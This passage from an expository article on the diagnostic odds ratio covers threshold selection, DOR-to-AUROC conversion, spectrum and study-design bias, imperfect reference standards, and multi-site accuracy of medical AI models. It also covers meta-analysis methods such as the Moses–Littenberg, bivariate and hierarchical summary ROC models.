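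Sampling error adds to the problem, because near the extremes the DOR depends on a cell with only a handful of people. Hassanzad and Hajian-Tilaki (2024), in *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers*, compared selection methods on three blood markers in 30 patients with inflammatory bowel disease and 30 healthy people:

| Marker | Highest Youden's index | Sensitivity / specificity | Highest DOR | Sensitivity / specificity |
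|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-reactive protein | 7 mg/L | 67% / 83% | 10 mg/L | 50% / 97% |
| Erythrocyte sedimentation rate | 39 mm/h | 40% / 87% | 60 mm/h | 20% / 97% |
| Malondialdehyde | 2.1 μmol/L | 50% / 93% | 2.3 μmol/L | 43% / 97% |

A specificity of 97% means one false positive among the 30 healthy people, and using the DOR to choose the threshold led to that point for all three markers. This is probably because one false positive is the smallest number for which the DOR can be calculated without a correction. For C-reactive protein, the DOR at that point is 29, and a second false positive would have cut it to 14, so the choice of threshold depended largely on one healthy person's blood sample.

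*Comparison of methods of optimal cut-point selection for biomarkers in diagnostic medicine* (2025) tested the DOR against four other methods of selecting a threshold in simulated data. The twelve set-ups used normal, gamma and exponential scores and AUROCs of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90, each with 1,000 simulated datasets at several sample sizes. The DOR gave extremely high thresholds with low sensitivity, and its estimates were furthest from the true optimum in every set-up. The confidence intervals for its threshold never contained the true value, while those for Youden's index usually did at least 94% of the time.

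The zero is partly an artefact, because the DOR has no true optimal threshold for normal scores of equal variance. The value the simulation used as the truth must therefore have depended on how far into the tail the calculation went. The lack of an optimum also explains why the error of the other methods shrank in larger samples while the DOR's did not. A larger sample contains more extreme scores, so the search can go further into the tail. The DOR also keeps rising with the threshold for exponential scores. If their AUROC is 0.90, it starts at 9 for the lowest thresholds and reaches about 31 at a false positive rate of 10% and 148 at 1%.

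The study also analysed three markers in 60 pregnant women whose membranes had ruptured early and 60 whose had not. For two of the markers, with AUROCs of 0.992 and 0.975, all five methods gave the same threshold. For creatinine, the DOR gave 41 μmol/L and the other four methods gave 21. The abstract suggests that the methods may agree when the AUROC is above 0.95, but creatinine's was 0.954. Three markers are also too few to support such a cutoff, and in theory agreement should become less likely as tests improve, because the bowl gets steeper. The methods more likely agreed on the two best markers because the groups overlapped so little that there were few thresholds to choose from.

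Youden's index peaks between the extreme thresholds, whereas the DOR can keep rising towards them. Sensitivity and the false positive rate both approach 0 at very high thresholds and 1 at very low ones, so the difference between them falls to 0 at either end. For two overlapping bell curves of equal spread, the peak is at the midpoint, where the curves cross. Böhning and colleagues and Hajian-Tilaki both recommend Youden's index over the DOR for choosing a cut-off. In the Thai data, the index is highest at 9, the cut-off Lotrakul and colleagues recommend, whereas the DOR is highest at 13. The questionnaire misses three of the 19 cases at 9 and seven at 13.

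Even when an index has a well-behaved peak, small studies can struggle to locate it. Levis and colleagues treated the pooled PHQ-9 records as a population in which Youden's index was highest at a cut-off of 8, then drew 1,000 random studies of 100 people from it. The cut-off with the highest index ranged from 2 to 21 across those studies, and sensitivity at the chosen cut-off was on average 6.4 percentage points too high. With 1,000 people per study, the range narrowed to between 5 and 11 and the overestimate fell to 1.8 points. Fixing the cut-off at 8 in advance removed the bias. So some of the DOR's instability in small studies would affect any method that picks a threshold and measures its accuracy in the same data, including the methods AI developers use to tune a model on a validation set.

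Hassanzad and Hajian-Tilaki advise against using Youden's index for a test meant to rule out cancer, because the index weights both error rates equally. They would first fix sensitivity, for example at 99%, and then check whether the resulting specificity is acceptable.

### Converting a DOR to an AUROC

The logistic formula converts a DOR to an AUROC without needing any other number, so it is easy to apply to any published DOR. Walter and Sinuff (2007), in *Studies reporting ROC curves of diagnostic and prediction data*, proposed the reverse conversion, from AUROCs to odds ratios, so that reviewers could combine studies that had reported different measures.

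The PHQ-9 data can be used to test the formula. At the standard cut-off of 10, the pooled DORs convert to AUROCs of 0.92 for semistructured interviews, 0.90 for the MINI and 0.85 for other fully structured interviews. Negeri and colleagues calculated 0.90, 0.88 and 0.84 from the whole range of cut-offs. Errors of 0.01 or 0.02 are small enough for most purposes, and they may come partly from the published areas, because joining a limited number of points with straight lines slightly underestimates the area under a smooth curve. At a cut-off of 5, however, the semistructured DOR of 55 converts to 0.94, which is 0.04 above the published area.

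Normal scores show the same pattern more strongly. In the example with a true AUROC of 0.92, the formula gives 0.91 when the threshold is at the midpoint, 0.93 at either mean, and 0.97 one standard deviation above the patients' mean. The error is larger when the spreads are unequal. In model B, one of the two models described earlier with an AUROC of 0.90, patients' scores were twice as spread out as healthy people's. Its DOR is about 150 at a false positive rate of 1% and about 14 at a rate of 40%, which the formula converts to AUROCs of 0.97 and 0.86. A reader with only one of these figures could not tell whether the estimated AUROC was too high or too low.

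Without an assumption about the shape of the curve, one point gives only a range for the area under it. Van den Hout (2003) derived upper and lower bounds in *The Area under an ROC Curve with Limited Information*, and Stein has since returned to the problem in *General bounds on the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve*. For the retinal model, with sensitivity and specificity both 90%, the area must lie between 0.81 and 0.99 if we assume only that the curve never falls. If the curve is also concave, meaning that it never gets steeper as the threshold is lowered, the range is 0.90 to 0.98. For the strict model's point, the range is 0.74 to 0.99 even if the curve is concave. A balanced threshold therefore narrows the possible AUROC much more than an extreme one does, although the formula returns 0.957 for both.

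The conversion is reasonable when a study reports DORs at several thresholds and they show no trend, or when there is good reason to think both groups' scores have a similar shape and spread and the single threshold lies well between them. Even then, the result is approximate. The conversion is not safe when either error rate is close to zero, when one group's scores are much more spread out than the other's, or when researchers picked the threshold because its DOR was high, since an inflated DOR gives an inflated area.

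Converting an AUROC to a DOR is riskier, because the same difference in AUROC corresponds to a larger difference in DOR as tests get better. Lotrakul and colleagues' AUROC of 0.89 had a fairly narrow 95% interval, from 0.85 to 0.92, but the corresponding DORs run from 13 to 34.

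## Whether the ratio stays the same when the patients change

The DOR is independent of prevalence only in the sense already proved, that it stays the same if the share of ill people changes and the test's error rates do not. But the error rates often change when the test is used in another hospital, because a hospital that sees more disease may also see sicker patients, receive them by a different route and confirm diagnoses differently. Glas and colleagues warn that the DOR, like every other measure of test performance, probably depends on the spectrum of disease severity.

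### Mild cases, severe cases and look-alikes

The spectrum is the mix of mild, severe and look-alike cases among the people tested. Suppose 50 of the 100 patients with the disease in the retinal example have severe disease, and the model catches 49 of them (98%). The other 50 have mild disease, and it catches 41 (82%). Of the 900 people without the disease, 600 have healthy eyes, and the model wrongly flags 30 of them (5%). The other 300 have a different eye condition that looks similar, and it wrongly flags 60 (20%). The totals are the same as before, with 90 true positives and 90 false positives.

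The next table keeps those four rates, the threshold and the 10% prevalence fixed, and changes only the kinds of people in each group.

| People tested | TP | FN | FP | TN | Sensitivity | Specificity | DOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe cases and plainly healthy people | 98 | 2 | 45 | 855 | 98% | 95% | 931 |
| Original mix | 90 | 10 | 90 | 810 | 90% | 90% | 81 |
| Three mild cases for every severe one | 86 | 14 | 90 | 810 | 86% | 90% | 55 |
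| Mild cases and look-alikes | 82 | 18 | 180 | 720 | 82% | 80% | 18 |

A developer who tested the model on photographs of advanced disease from a specialist archive and photographs of healthy volunteers would report the DOR of 931, but a clinic that used it on doubtful cases would get a DOR closer to 18. The proof that the DOR doesn't depend on prevalence doesn't apply here, because a different mix of cases changes the model's error rates.

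### How much study design changes the DOR

Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999), in *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*, measured how flaws in study design affect the DOR, using 184 published studies containing 218 test evaluations. They compared studies of the same test and calculated a relative diagnostic odds ratio (RDOR), which is the DOR in studies with a particular flaw divided by the DOR in studies without it. Studies that compared a diseased group with a separate control group had DORs 3.0 times as high as studies of an ordinary clinical population (95% interval 2.0 to 4.5).

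If that average applied to the retinal model, and its DOR of 81 came from a case-control study, a clinic could expect a DOR of about 27. If the false positive and false negative rates were equal, sensitivity and specificity would both be 84% instead of 90%.

The DOR was also 2.2 times as high (1.5 to 3.3) when researchers used one reference standard for people who tested positive and another for people who tested negative. It was 1.3 times as high (1.0 to 1.9) when the person applying the reference standard already knew the test result. Poor reporting was also associated with a higher DOR, which was 1.7 times as high in studies that did not describe the criteria for the test and 1.4 times as high in those that did not describe the population. Only 15 of the 218 evaluations met all eight quality criteria that Lijmer and colleagues applied.

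Researchers repeated the analysis in 2006 with 487 studies from 31 other meta-analyses. Their estimate for studies of severe cases and healthy controls was even higher, an RDOR of 4.9, but the confidence interval was 0.6 to 37. Only five studies had that design, and they covered two tests. The overestimate was large for a blood test for bacterial infection and much smaller for a questionnaire about alcohol. The 1999 analysis had assumed that a flaw has the same effect on every test, which probably made its intervals too narrow.

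The 2006 analysis also found higher DORs in studies that collected their data retrospectively (RDOR 1.6, interval 1.1 to 2.2), as AI studies do when they run a model on stored images. Studies that selected patients because a doctor had referred them for the test, rather than because of their symptoms, had DORs half as high (0.5, interval 0.3 to 0.9). The researchers tentatively suggest that doctors may treat the obvious cases without the test and never refer obviously healthy people for it, so the patients who are tested are the ones who are hard to classify.

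A further analysis covered 705 studies from 49 meta-analyses. It apparently combined the two earlier collections, since their 218 and 487 studies add up to 705, so it is not independent evidence. The only design feature with a clear effect was the use of different reference standards, with an RDOR of 1.8 (1.0 to 3.1). The other effects, including that of case-control designs, were not statistically significant and varied widely between meta-analyses. It is reasonable to expect a case-control study to overstate a test's accuracy, but the size of the bias is too uncertain to justify dividing the study's DOR by three.

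The flaw of leaving some people's results unverified had no consistent effect in either the 1999 or the 2006 analysis. This fits the earlier example, in which examining only a random tenth of the negatives left the DOR unchanged.

Biased studies can also affect the reviews that include them. *The impact of including different study designs in meta-analyses* (Parker, Gómez Saez and colleagues, 2012) examined 95 meta-analyses containing 976 studies. Meta-analyses that mixed study designs had about three times the odds of reporting good accuracy (3.07, interval 1.16 to 8.11) as those restricted to clinically relevant patients. This figure compares the odds that a meta-analysis reports good accuracy, so it is not an RDOR.

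Differences between patients can affect a test's accuracy even when the study design has no flaw. Dinnes (2008), in *The influence of spectrum (case-mix) on diagnostic test accuracy*, reanalyzed published reviews and found strong evidence of an effect in 32 of 50 investigations of spectrum-related characteristics. Not all of these effects were on the DOR, because her models also allowed the threshold and the shape of the curve to differ between groups.

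### How accuracy varies with prevalence

If prevalence tends to change along with the spectrum, sensitivity and specificity should vary with prevalence across real studies, although their formulas don't require it. In *Sensitivity and specificity do vary with disease prevalence*, Leeflang, Bossuyt and Irwig divided the reasons for this variation into real ones and artefacts. The real reasons include a sicker population and radiologists who find more disease because they expect to. The artefacts include selective exclusion of difficult patients and mistakes in the reference standard.

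A 2013 reanalysis of 416 studies from 23 meta-analyses measured how much sensitivity and specificity varied with prevalence. It excluded case-control studies because researchers set the prevalence in those. Sensitivity or specificity changed by 0 to 40 percentage points between the lowest and highest prevalence within a meta-analysis, and the association with prevalence was statistically significant in eight of the 23. Specificity was generally lower where prevalence was higher, while sensitivity showed no overall pattern. Specificity likely falls because, where the disease is common, more of the people without it have conditions that resemble it. They may have come to a specialist hospital because something looked wrong.

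On average, the log odds of a correct negative result fell by 0.02 for each extra percentage point of prevalence. If sensitivity stayed the same, a prevalence 20 points higher would therefore lower the DOR by about a third.

The most striking example in that reanalysis is a type of CT scan for blood clots in the lungs:

| Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity | LR+ | DOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 69% | 97% | 25.4 | about 72 |
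| 82% | 98% | 58% | 2.35 | about 68 |

The DORs, calculated here from the rounded percentages, are nearly equal, although the scan misses nearly a third of patients in one setting and raises a false alarm in 42% of healthy people in the other. Both error rates moved as they would if radiologists had lowered their threshold for calling a scan positive. The DOR changes little with that kind of shift, which a defender could count in its favor. But a doctor needs the likelihood ratio for her own setting. If a patient has a 30% chance of a clot before the scan, a positive result raises it to 89% using the LR+ from a study with a similar prevalence, but to 73% using the LR+ from a study with a prevalence of 57%.

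A much larger 2023 analysis of 6,909 studies in Cochrane reviews found that both error rates change with prevalence. Compared with the quarter of studies with the lowest prevalence, the quarter with the highest had 1.47 times the odds of a correct result among people with the disease, but only 0.47 times the odds among people without it. Multiplying these gives an RDOR of about 0.69. This is approximate because the analysis estimated the two figures separately, but it suggests that the DOR falls by around 30% while the odds of a correct result in people without the disease fall by more than half. The DOR therefore varies less than specificity across real populations, because the rise in sensitivity partly offsets the fall in specificity.

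Neither analysis shows that prevalence itself changes accuracy. In six of the seven meta-analyses in the 2013 data that allowed the comparison, prevalence predicted specificity better than any recorded study feature did. Prevalence probably reflects differences between patients that the original reports didn't describe.

### When the reference standard makes mistakes

So far the reference standard has always been right. In practice, specialists disagree and biopsies miss tumours. Suppose the retinal model still has a true sensitivity and specificity of 90%, for a true DOR of 81, while the specialist who serves as the reference standard has 95% for both. Suppose also that their errors are independent given the true state, which means that a patient the specialist misses is no more likely than any other patient to be missed by the model. Among 10,000 people, researchers would expect these counts:

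| True prevalence | Both positive | Only specialist positive | Only model positive | Both negative | Observed sensitivity | Observed specificity | Observed DOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,300 | 700 | 700 | 4,300 | 86% | 86% | 38 |
| 10% | 900 | 500 | 900 | 7,700 | 64% | 90% | 15 |
| 1% | 135 | 455 | 945 | 8,465 | 23% | 90% | 2.7 |

At 1% prevalence, the specialist correctly diagnoses 95 of the 100 people with the disease, but she also diagnoses it in 495 of the 9,900 people without it. About 84% of the people she diagnoses are therefore healthy. The model correctly clears most of these healthy people, but the researchers count each correct result as a missed case. Observed sensitivity falls sharply, and so does the DOR. When nearly everyone is ill, most of the people the specialist calls healthy actually have the disease, so observed specificity falls instead and again lowers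 the DOR.

When the reference standard is imperfect, the DOR changes with prevalence even if the model and the specialist behave the same way. The proof that the DOR is independent of prevalence assumes that patients are grouped by whether they truly have the disease. An imperfect standard puts some patients in the wrong group, and their share of each group depends on prevalence.

The model's errors are often not independent of the specialist's, because a faint lesion is hard for everyone to see. When both make the same mistake, the study counts the model's result as correct. At 10% prevalence, if the model repeated 70% of the specialist's mistakes, the observed DOR would be 80, which almost matches the true value, but only by coincidence. If it repeated all of them, the observed DOR would be 489, six times the true value. Shared mistakes are a particular worry when the specialists who judge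 a model also labeled its training data, since the model may have learned their mistakes.

A better reference standard can also change what counts as the disease. In *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026) used CT scans to check an AI system that reads chest X-rays. CT shows small nodules that nobody could find on an X-ray, and counting those as cases would have given the AI misses it could not have avoided. Basar and colleagues therefore counted an abnormality only if radiologists also judged it visible on the X-ray. This is sensible for evaluating an X-ray reader, but it brings back the radiologists' judgement that CT was meant to replace. A DOR from this study isn't comparable with one that uses CT alone.

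### One AI system at several hospitals

An AI model with a locked threshold applies the same rule at every site, so testing it at several shows how much the patients, equipment and reference standard affect the DOR. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis for reduced use of immunohistochemistry*, Blilie, Mulliqi and colleagues (2025) used slides from three laboratories to test a model that detects cancer in prostate biopsies. They included only difficult slides, for which a pathologist had ordered an extra stain before deciding. The results below use a threshold of 0.50 for all three laboratories, and the DORs and intervals are calculated from the published counts.

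| Laboratory | Slides with cancer | TP | FN | FP | TN | Sensitivity | Specificity | DOR (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stavanger, Norway | 45% | 96 | 9 | 9 | 120 | 91% | 93% | 142 (54–372) |
| Dommartin, France | 41% | 43 | 3 | 3 | 63 | 93% | 95% | 301 (58–1,560) |
| Lausanne, Switzerland | 60% | 89 | 10 | 11 | 54 | 90% | 83% | 44 (17–110) |

The French DOR is nearly seven times the Swiss one, although sensitivity is similar at all three sites and specificity differs by only 12 percentage points. The intervals overlap, and they are somewhat too narrow because many patients contributed more than one slide, so the true difference could be much smaller.

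Familiarity with the laboratory doesn't explain the order. The model's training data included slides from Stavanger but none from France, where it did best. The scanner doesn't explain the gap between France and Switzerland either, because both sets of slides went through the same device.

At a much lower threshold, 0.01, the model missed no cancers at any site, but its specificity was 81% in Norway, 71% in France and 52% in Switzerland. Blilie and colleagues suspect that this variation comes from differences in when pathologists order the extra stain. Some laboratories may order it for mildly suspicious slides and others only for very suspicious ones, which would make the benign slides in the study easier to classify in some places than in others. With no false negatives, the DOR is infinite at all three laboratories, so it does not reflect the differences in specificity, which matter because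 the model is meant to save unnecessary stains.

The study also shows that the reference standard can be unreliable. Two pathologists reviewed the cancers the model missed at the 0.50 threshold. Six of the nine in Norway looked low-grade, and even with the extra stain, the reviewers would not have made a definite diagnosis of cancer in four of those six. Counting those four as benign would raise the Norwegian DOR from 142 to 265. But that correction would be one-sided, because the reviewers did not check for mistakes in slides where the model and the original diagnosis agreed.

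The differences are larger in *Validating ECG-Based Artificial Intelligence Models for Cardiomyopathy Detection in Obstetric Patients* (2026), which tested whether AI could detect a weakly pumping heart from an electrocardiogram. These are the results of one of its models at four of the sites:

| Site | Cases found | Healthy people cleared | AUROC | DOR (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia, US | 12 of 24 | 102 of 113 | 0.80 | 9 (3–26) |
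| Israel | 6 of 19 | 603 of 618 | 0.86 | 19 (6–55) |
| Pakistan | 4 of 18 | 208 of 209 | 0.80 | 59 (6–570) |
| Nigeria | 13 of 17 | 537 of 552 | 0.93 | 116 (34–400) |

The intervals for Georgia and Nigeria do not overlap. Comparing the highest and lowest values exaggerates the gap, but the AUROCs differ too, so a shifted threshold probably doesn't explain all of it. The results from Pakistan show why the DOR should not be read alone. The model missed 14 of 18 patients there, yet its DOR was more than six times that in Georgia, where it found half of the patients. A second false positive in Pakistan would have halved the DOR there.

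Basar and colleagues found similar variation with their commercial X-ray system at four hospitals in Turkey and Bulgaria. For consolidation (areas of lung filled with fluid or other material), prevalence ranged from 4.7% to 27.8%, sensitivity from 43% to 86% and specificity from 73% to 92%. The hospital with the lowest prevalence had only 14 cases. Each hospital's own radiologists set the reference standard, so some of the variation may come from differences between radiologists rather than from the AI.

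In tuberculosis screening, a change of setting can produce more false alarms. *Beyond overall accuracy*, a 2026 review of AI that reads chest X-rays for the disease, reports that the qXR system kept a sensitivity of about 91% among hospital inpatients in Lima but had a specificity of only 32% to 44%, which implies a DOR between 5 and 8. The review also describes a seven-country comparison in which using the same threshold for both sexes gave lower sensitivity in women and lower specificity in men. Two groups like that can need different thresholds even when their DORs are similar, as they were for the men and women in Pepe and colleagues' hypothetical example.

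Some systems perform more consistently across hospitals. AuntMinnie's *AI fracture detection device validated across three European hospitals* reports a test of one system on 500 consecutive patients at each of three hospitals in Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands. Sensitivity was between 80% and 86% and specificity between 93% and 96%, which most clinicians would call consistent. Yet values within those ranges allow DORs from 53 to 147, so differences of a few percentage points in sensitivity and specificity can produce a nearly threefold difference in DOR between two hospitals.

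## How the ratio is used to combine studies

A test's accuracy usually differs from one hospital to the next, as it did for the AI systems just described, but reviewers who combine the published studies still have to estimate how good the test is overall. Meta-analysis became the main use of the DOR because some of this variation comes from differences in threshold. In 2003, Glas and colleagues predicted that the odds ratio would remain in meta-analysis even as better methods arrived, because it was so convenient in statistical modelling. It is still used there, although its role has shrunk.

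### Why simple pooling fails

Suppose one study tests the retinal model at the strict threshold (50% sensitivity, 98.8% specificity) and another at the lenient one (99% and 45%). Both give a DOR of 81. Averaging the sensitivities and specificities gives 74.5% and 71.9%, a DOR of only 7.5. If the studies differ only in threshold, the model never performs that badly. The average is too low because the ROC curve bows upward, so the average of two points on it lies below the curve.

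Adding up the raw counts doesn't work either. Here are two hospitals of equal size, one using the original threshold and the other the strict one:

| | TP | FN | FP | TN | Sensitivity | Specificity | DOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 90 | 10 | 90 | 810 | 90% | 90% | 81 |
| Hospital B | 50 | 50 | 11 | 889 | 50% | 98.8% | 81 |
| Merged | 140 | 60 | 101 | 1,699 | 70% | 94.4% | 39 |

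The test has a DOR of 81 in both hospitals and 39 in the merged table. Merging can also inflate the DOR when prevalence differs. For example, a useless test might flag 80% of patients, whether or not they are ill, at a hospital where half are ill, and 20% at an equally large hospital where a tenth are ill. Its DOR is 1 at each hospital but 3.3 in the merged table, because a positive result partly indicates which hospital a person attended.

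A reviewer can avoid both problems by calculating a DOR within each study and then combining the results. The Mantel–Haenszel method, for example, gives a DOR of 81 for the two hospitals and 1 for the useless test. Glas and colleagues accept this kind of direct pooling when the DOR differs between studies only by chance. Often it differs by more than that, and a clinic can't work out what sensitivity to expect from a pooled DOR alone.

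### The Moses–Littenberg method

In 1993 Lincoln Moses, Benjamin Littenberg and a colleague published a method that allows the DOR to change with the threshold and produces a whole curve. It needs only ordinary linear regression. The steps are:

1. Add 0.5 to all four cells of any table that contains a zero. (Some reviewers add it to every table.)
2. For each study, calculate the log odds, or logit, of the true positive rate and of the false positive rate.
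3. Subtract the second logit from the first to get D, which is the log DOR.
4. Add the two logits to get S, which stands in for the threshold.
5. Fit a straight line through the studies, D = a + bS.
6. Convert the line back into sensitivities and false positive rates and draw it on the ROC graph. This is the summary ROC curve.

S works as a stand-in because it rises with the share of people a test flags. It is 0 when sensitivity equals specificity, negative for strict thresholds and positive for lenient ones. The three versions of the retinal model give:

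| Model | Logit of sensitivity | Logit of false positive rate | D | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0 | −4.39 | 4.39 | −4.39 |
| Retinal | 2.20 | −2.20 | 4.39 | 0 |
| Lenient | 4.60 | 0.20 | 4.39 | 4.80 |

The line through these points is flat, with a = 4.39 and b = 0. Whenever b is 0, the DOR is e^a at every threshold, and the summary curve is the symmetric curve of constant DOR described earlier. The general equation, which follows from rearranging D = a + bS, is

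logit(sensitivity) = a/(1 − b) + [(1 + b)/(1 − b)] × logit(FPR)

If b isn't 0, the curve is lopsided and e^a is the DOR only at the point where S = 0, called Q*. This point can lie far from all of the studies, for instance when they all used strict thresholds.

A straight line is also the wrong shape for some tests. It can roughly follow the steady change in DOR that occurs when scores have logistic distributions with unequal spread, but not the U-shaped curve that occurs when scores are normally distributed. If the studies lie evenly on both sides of the curve's midpoint, the fitted line will be flat even though the DOR is higher at both ends.

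Cochrane, an international network that produces systematic reviews, publishes a handbook for test accuracy reviews. Its *Supplementary material 1 to Chapter 10* (Takwoingi, Dendukuri and colleagues, 2023) gives the counts from 37 studies of anti-CCP, a blood test for rheumatoid arthritis. Sensitivity ranges from 39% to 100% and specificity from 65% to 100%. Applying the steps above to these counts, with every study weighted equally, gives a = 3.88 and b = 0.01. Because b is close to zero, the summary DOR is about 48 at nearly any threshold. The DORs of the individual studies vary widely, from 3 to about 1,600.

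### Comparing two kinds of scan

The same regression can compare tests or groups of studies. The reviewer adds a variable X that is 1 for one group and 0 for the other:

D = a + bS + cX

Here e^c is the RDOR of the first group relative to the second at the same value of S. The estimates of how much flawed study designs inflate the DOR came from regressions like this.

Glas and colleagues demonstrate the method with two kinds of magnetic resonance angiography, a blood vessel scan, used to find blocked arteries in the limbs. The older technique, 2D time-of-flight, had an intercept of 4.13 and a slope of 0.41. The newer one, 3D with a gadolinium contrast agent, had an intercept of 5.93 and a slope of −0.37. The intercepts give summary DORs of e^4.13 = 62 and e^5.93 = 376, which makes the newer scan look about six times as good.

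But the slopes point in opposite directions, so the size of the advantage depends on the threshold. The two fitted lines imply:

| S | 2D: sensitivity / specificity | 2D DOR | 3D: sensitivity / specificity | 3D DOR | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (strict) | 66% / 93% | 27 | 91% / 99% | 788 | 29 |
| 0 | 89% / 89% | 62 | 95% / 95% | 376 | 6.0 |
| 2 (lenient) | 97% / 81% | 141 | 97% / 83% | 179 | 1.3 |

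The newer scan is far better than the older one at a strict threshold but practically equal to it at a lenient one. Glas and colleagues acknowledge that the nonzero slopes limit a direct comparison of 62 with 376. They then put all the studies into one regression to look for other differences between them. Radiologists who looked at the source images or reformatted slices as well as the standard projections had DORs 4.5 times as high (95% interval 1.5 to 14) as those who used the projections alone. Adjusted for this difference in image processing, the RDOR for the newer scan was 7.5 (2.8 to 22).

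That is good evidence that the newer scan separates patients better on average. But a single RDOR assumes the same ratio at every threshold, and the separate lines have different slopes, which suggests that the ratio varies. Glas and colleagues give no standard errors for the slopes, so the difference could be due to chance.

### What was wrong with the regression

Linear regression assumes that the variable on the horizontal axis is known exactly, but S is estimated from the same small counts as D. If a study happens to miss one fewer patient, both rise. The method also doesn't separate scatter due to small samples from real differences between studies. Dinnes, Mallett and colleagues (2016) point out in *The Moses–Littenberg meta-analytical method generates systematic differences in test accuracy* that its confidence intervals and *p*-values may therefore be invalid.

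Neither of the usual ways of weighting the studies solves this. With equal weights, a study of 114 people in the anti-CCP data counts as much as a study of 3,414. Leaving out the smaller study, which missed no patients, lowers the geometric mean of the DORs from 47 to 43.

The alternative is to weight each study by the inverse of the variance of its log DOR, which is standard in meta-analyses of treatments. With diagnostic tests, this gives more weight to studies with worse results. Suppose two studies each have 100 patients and 100 healthy people. One finds a sensitivity and specificity of 80% each, for a DOR of 16, and the other finds 90% for both, for a DOR of 81. The variance is 0.125 in the first and 0.222 in the second, because the second has fewer errors and smaller cell counts increase the variance. The study with the lower DOR gets 78% more weight, although both are the same size,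 and the pooled DOR is 29 instead of the 36 that equal weights would give.

The 0.5 correction also pulls down the highest DORs, since studies with no errors of one kind are the ones that need it.

Reviewers kept using the method long after statisticians had identified these faults. Dinnes and colleagues cite a count in which 43% of 760 meta-analyses published between 1987 and 2009 used it. In a later survey of reviewers who had relied on older approaches, three-quarters believed their approach was currently recommended.

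### The models that replaced it

Reviewers now use two models to combine diagnostic studies. Rutter and Gatsonis published the hierarchical summary ROC model in 2001. Reitsma, Glas and colleagues proposed the bivariate model for diagnostic reviews in 2005.

The bivariate model has two levels. In the version Cochrane's code uses, the number of true positives within each study follows a binomial distribution that depends on the study's true sensitivity, and the number of true negatives follows one that depends on its true specificity. A study with no false positives therefore needs no correction, and a small study automatically has less influence than a large one. Between studies, the logits of sensitivity and specificity follow a joint normal distribution with five parameters: two means, two variances and a correlation. If studies differ mainly in threshold, the correlation is negative, because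 a looser threshold raises sensitivity and lowers specificity.

The DOR isn't one of the five parameters, but it follows from the two means:

DOR = exp(mean logit sensitivity + mean logit specificity)

For anti-CCP, Takwoingi and colleagues obtain a correlation of −0.48 and means of 0.654 and 3.110, which correspond to a sensitivity of 66% and a specificity of 96%. The DOR is e^3.763, or 43, with a 95% interval of about 32 to 58. The equal-weight regression gave 48, so the choice of method makes little difference here. Simply merging the counts of all 37 studies also gives 43, but as the two hospitals show, that agreement is luck, and a reviewer couldn't have predicted it.

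In the hierarchical summary ROC model the DOR has a more central place. Each study has an accuracy parameter α and a threshold parameter θ, and both vary between studies. A shape parameter β is common to all of them. The share of people who test positive is given by

logit(share positive) = (θ + αX) × exp(−βX)

where X is ½ for patients and −½ for healthy people. When β is 0, the logit is θ + α/2 for patients and θ − α/2 for healthy people. The difference is α, so α is the log DOR, and the sum is 2θ, so θ is half of S. The model keeps the two quantities that Moses and Littenberg used, but estimates them from the counts and allows for sampling error in both. Adding a group variable to the accuracy part gives an RDOR.

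Without such variables, the two models are mathematically equivalent. When a reviewer compares groups, the bivariate model estimates how sensitivity and specificity differ between them, while the hierarchical model estimates how the DOR and the threshold differ. The bivariate model is therefore the better choice for a reviewer who wants to know whether a new scan misses fewer patients.

### The old and new methods on 26 datasets

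Dinnes and colleagues reanalyzed 26 datasets from published reviews with both the Moses–Littenberg regression and the hierarchical model to measure how much the choice of method matters. The reviews had a median of 16 studies. At the centre of the data, the regression's DOR was a median of 7% lower than the hierarchical model's with equal weights and 42% lower with inverse-variance weights. At Q*, which often lay outside the data, the median differences were 22% and 47%, respectively.

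The gap depended heavily on how good the test was. This table shows the median of the regression's DOR divided by the hierarchical model's DOR, at the centre of the data:

| DOR in the hierarchical model | Datasets | Equal weights | Inverse-variance weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | 9 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| 35 to 100 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Over 100 | 7 | 0.62 | 0.42 |

With equal weights, the old method understates accuracy on average only when the DOR exceeds 100, but with inverse-variance weights it understates the accuracy of even mediocre tests, as the example of the two equal-sized studies suggests. A typical 42% reduction would lower the retinal model's DOR from 81 to 47, which at a balanced threshold means a sensitivity and specificity of 87% instead of 90%. Many of the real differences were larger. In 8 of the 26 reviews, the old method put sensitivity or specificity 10% to 23%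 below the hierarchical estimate, and in another 12 it was 5% to 9% below.

Comparisons between groups of studies were even less reliable. The regression's RDORs were a median of 13% lower with equal weights and 20% lower with inverse-variance weights, and a difference that was statistically significant by one method often had a quite different *p*-value by the other. Dinnes and colleagues call the agreement poor but don't count how many conclusions would have changed. They suggest that the well-known estimates of design-related bias may need to be re-examined because they used the old regression. If the average pattern applies, the true biases are larger than published, but individual datasets had errors in both directions.

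The true DORs for these real datasets are unknown, so the comparison alone shows only that the methods disagree. The newer, hierarchical model deserves more trust because its assumptions fit how the counts arise, but it doesn't always converge. Dinnes and colleagues had to drop three of their 29 datasets for this reason. Convergence tends to fail when there are few studies or when nearly all of them report perfect specificity. In such cases, they recommend simplifying the hierarchical model, for example by assuming a symmetric curve, rather than going back to the regression.

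### Looking for missing studies

If researchers tend not to publish disappointing results from small studies, a meta-analysis will miss those results and its pooled accuracy will be too high. The usual check is a funnel plot, which shows each study's result against its precision. Small studies scatter more widely than large ones, so the points should form a symmetric funnel, and a gap on the unfavorable side suggests that some studies are missing.

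The DOR suits a funnel plot because it gives one number per study. Sensitivity and specificity would require two plots, and differences in threshold between studies would scatter the points in both. Egger's test, the most common check for missing studies in reviews of treatments, uses the standard error as its measure of precision and checks whether it is related to the log odds ratio. But the standard error of the log DOR depends on the DOR itself and on the threshold, as the two equal-sized studies showed, so the test can find a relationship when no study is missing.

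Deeks, Macaskill and Irwig (2005), in *The performance of tests of publication bias and other sample size effects*, replaced the standard error with a quantity that depends only on the numbers of people tested. The effective sample size is

ESS = 4 × patients × healthy people / (patients + healthy people)

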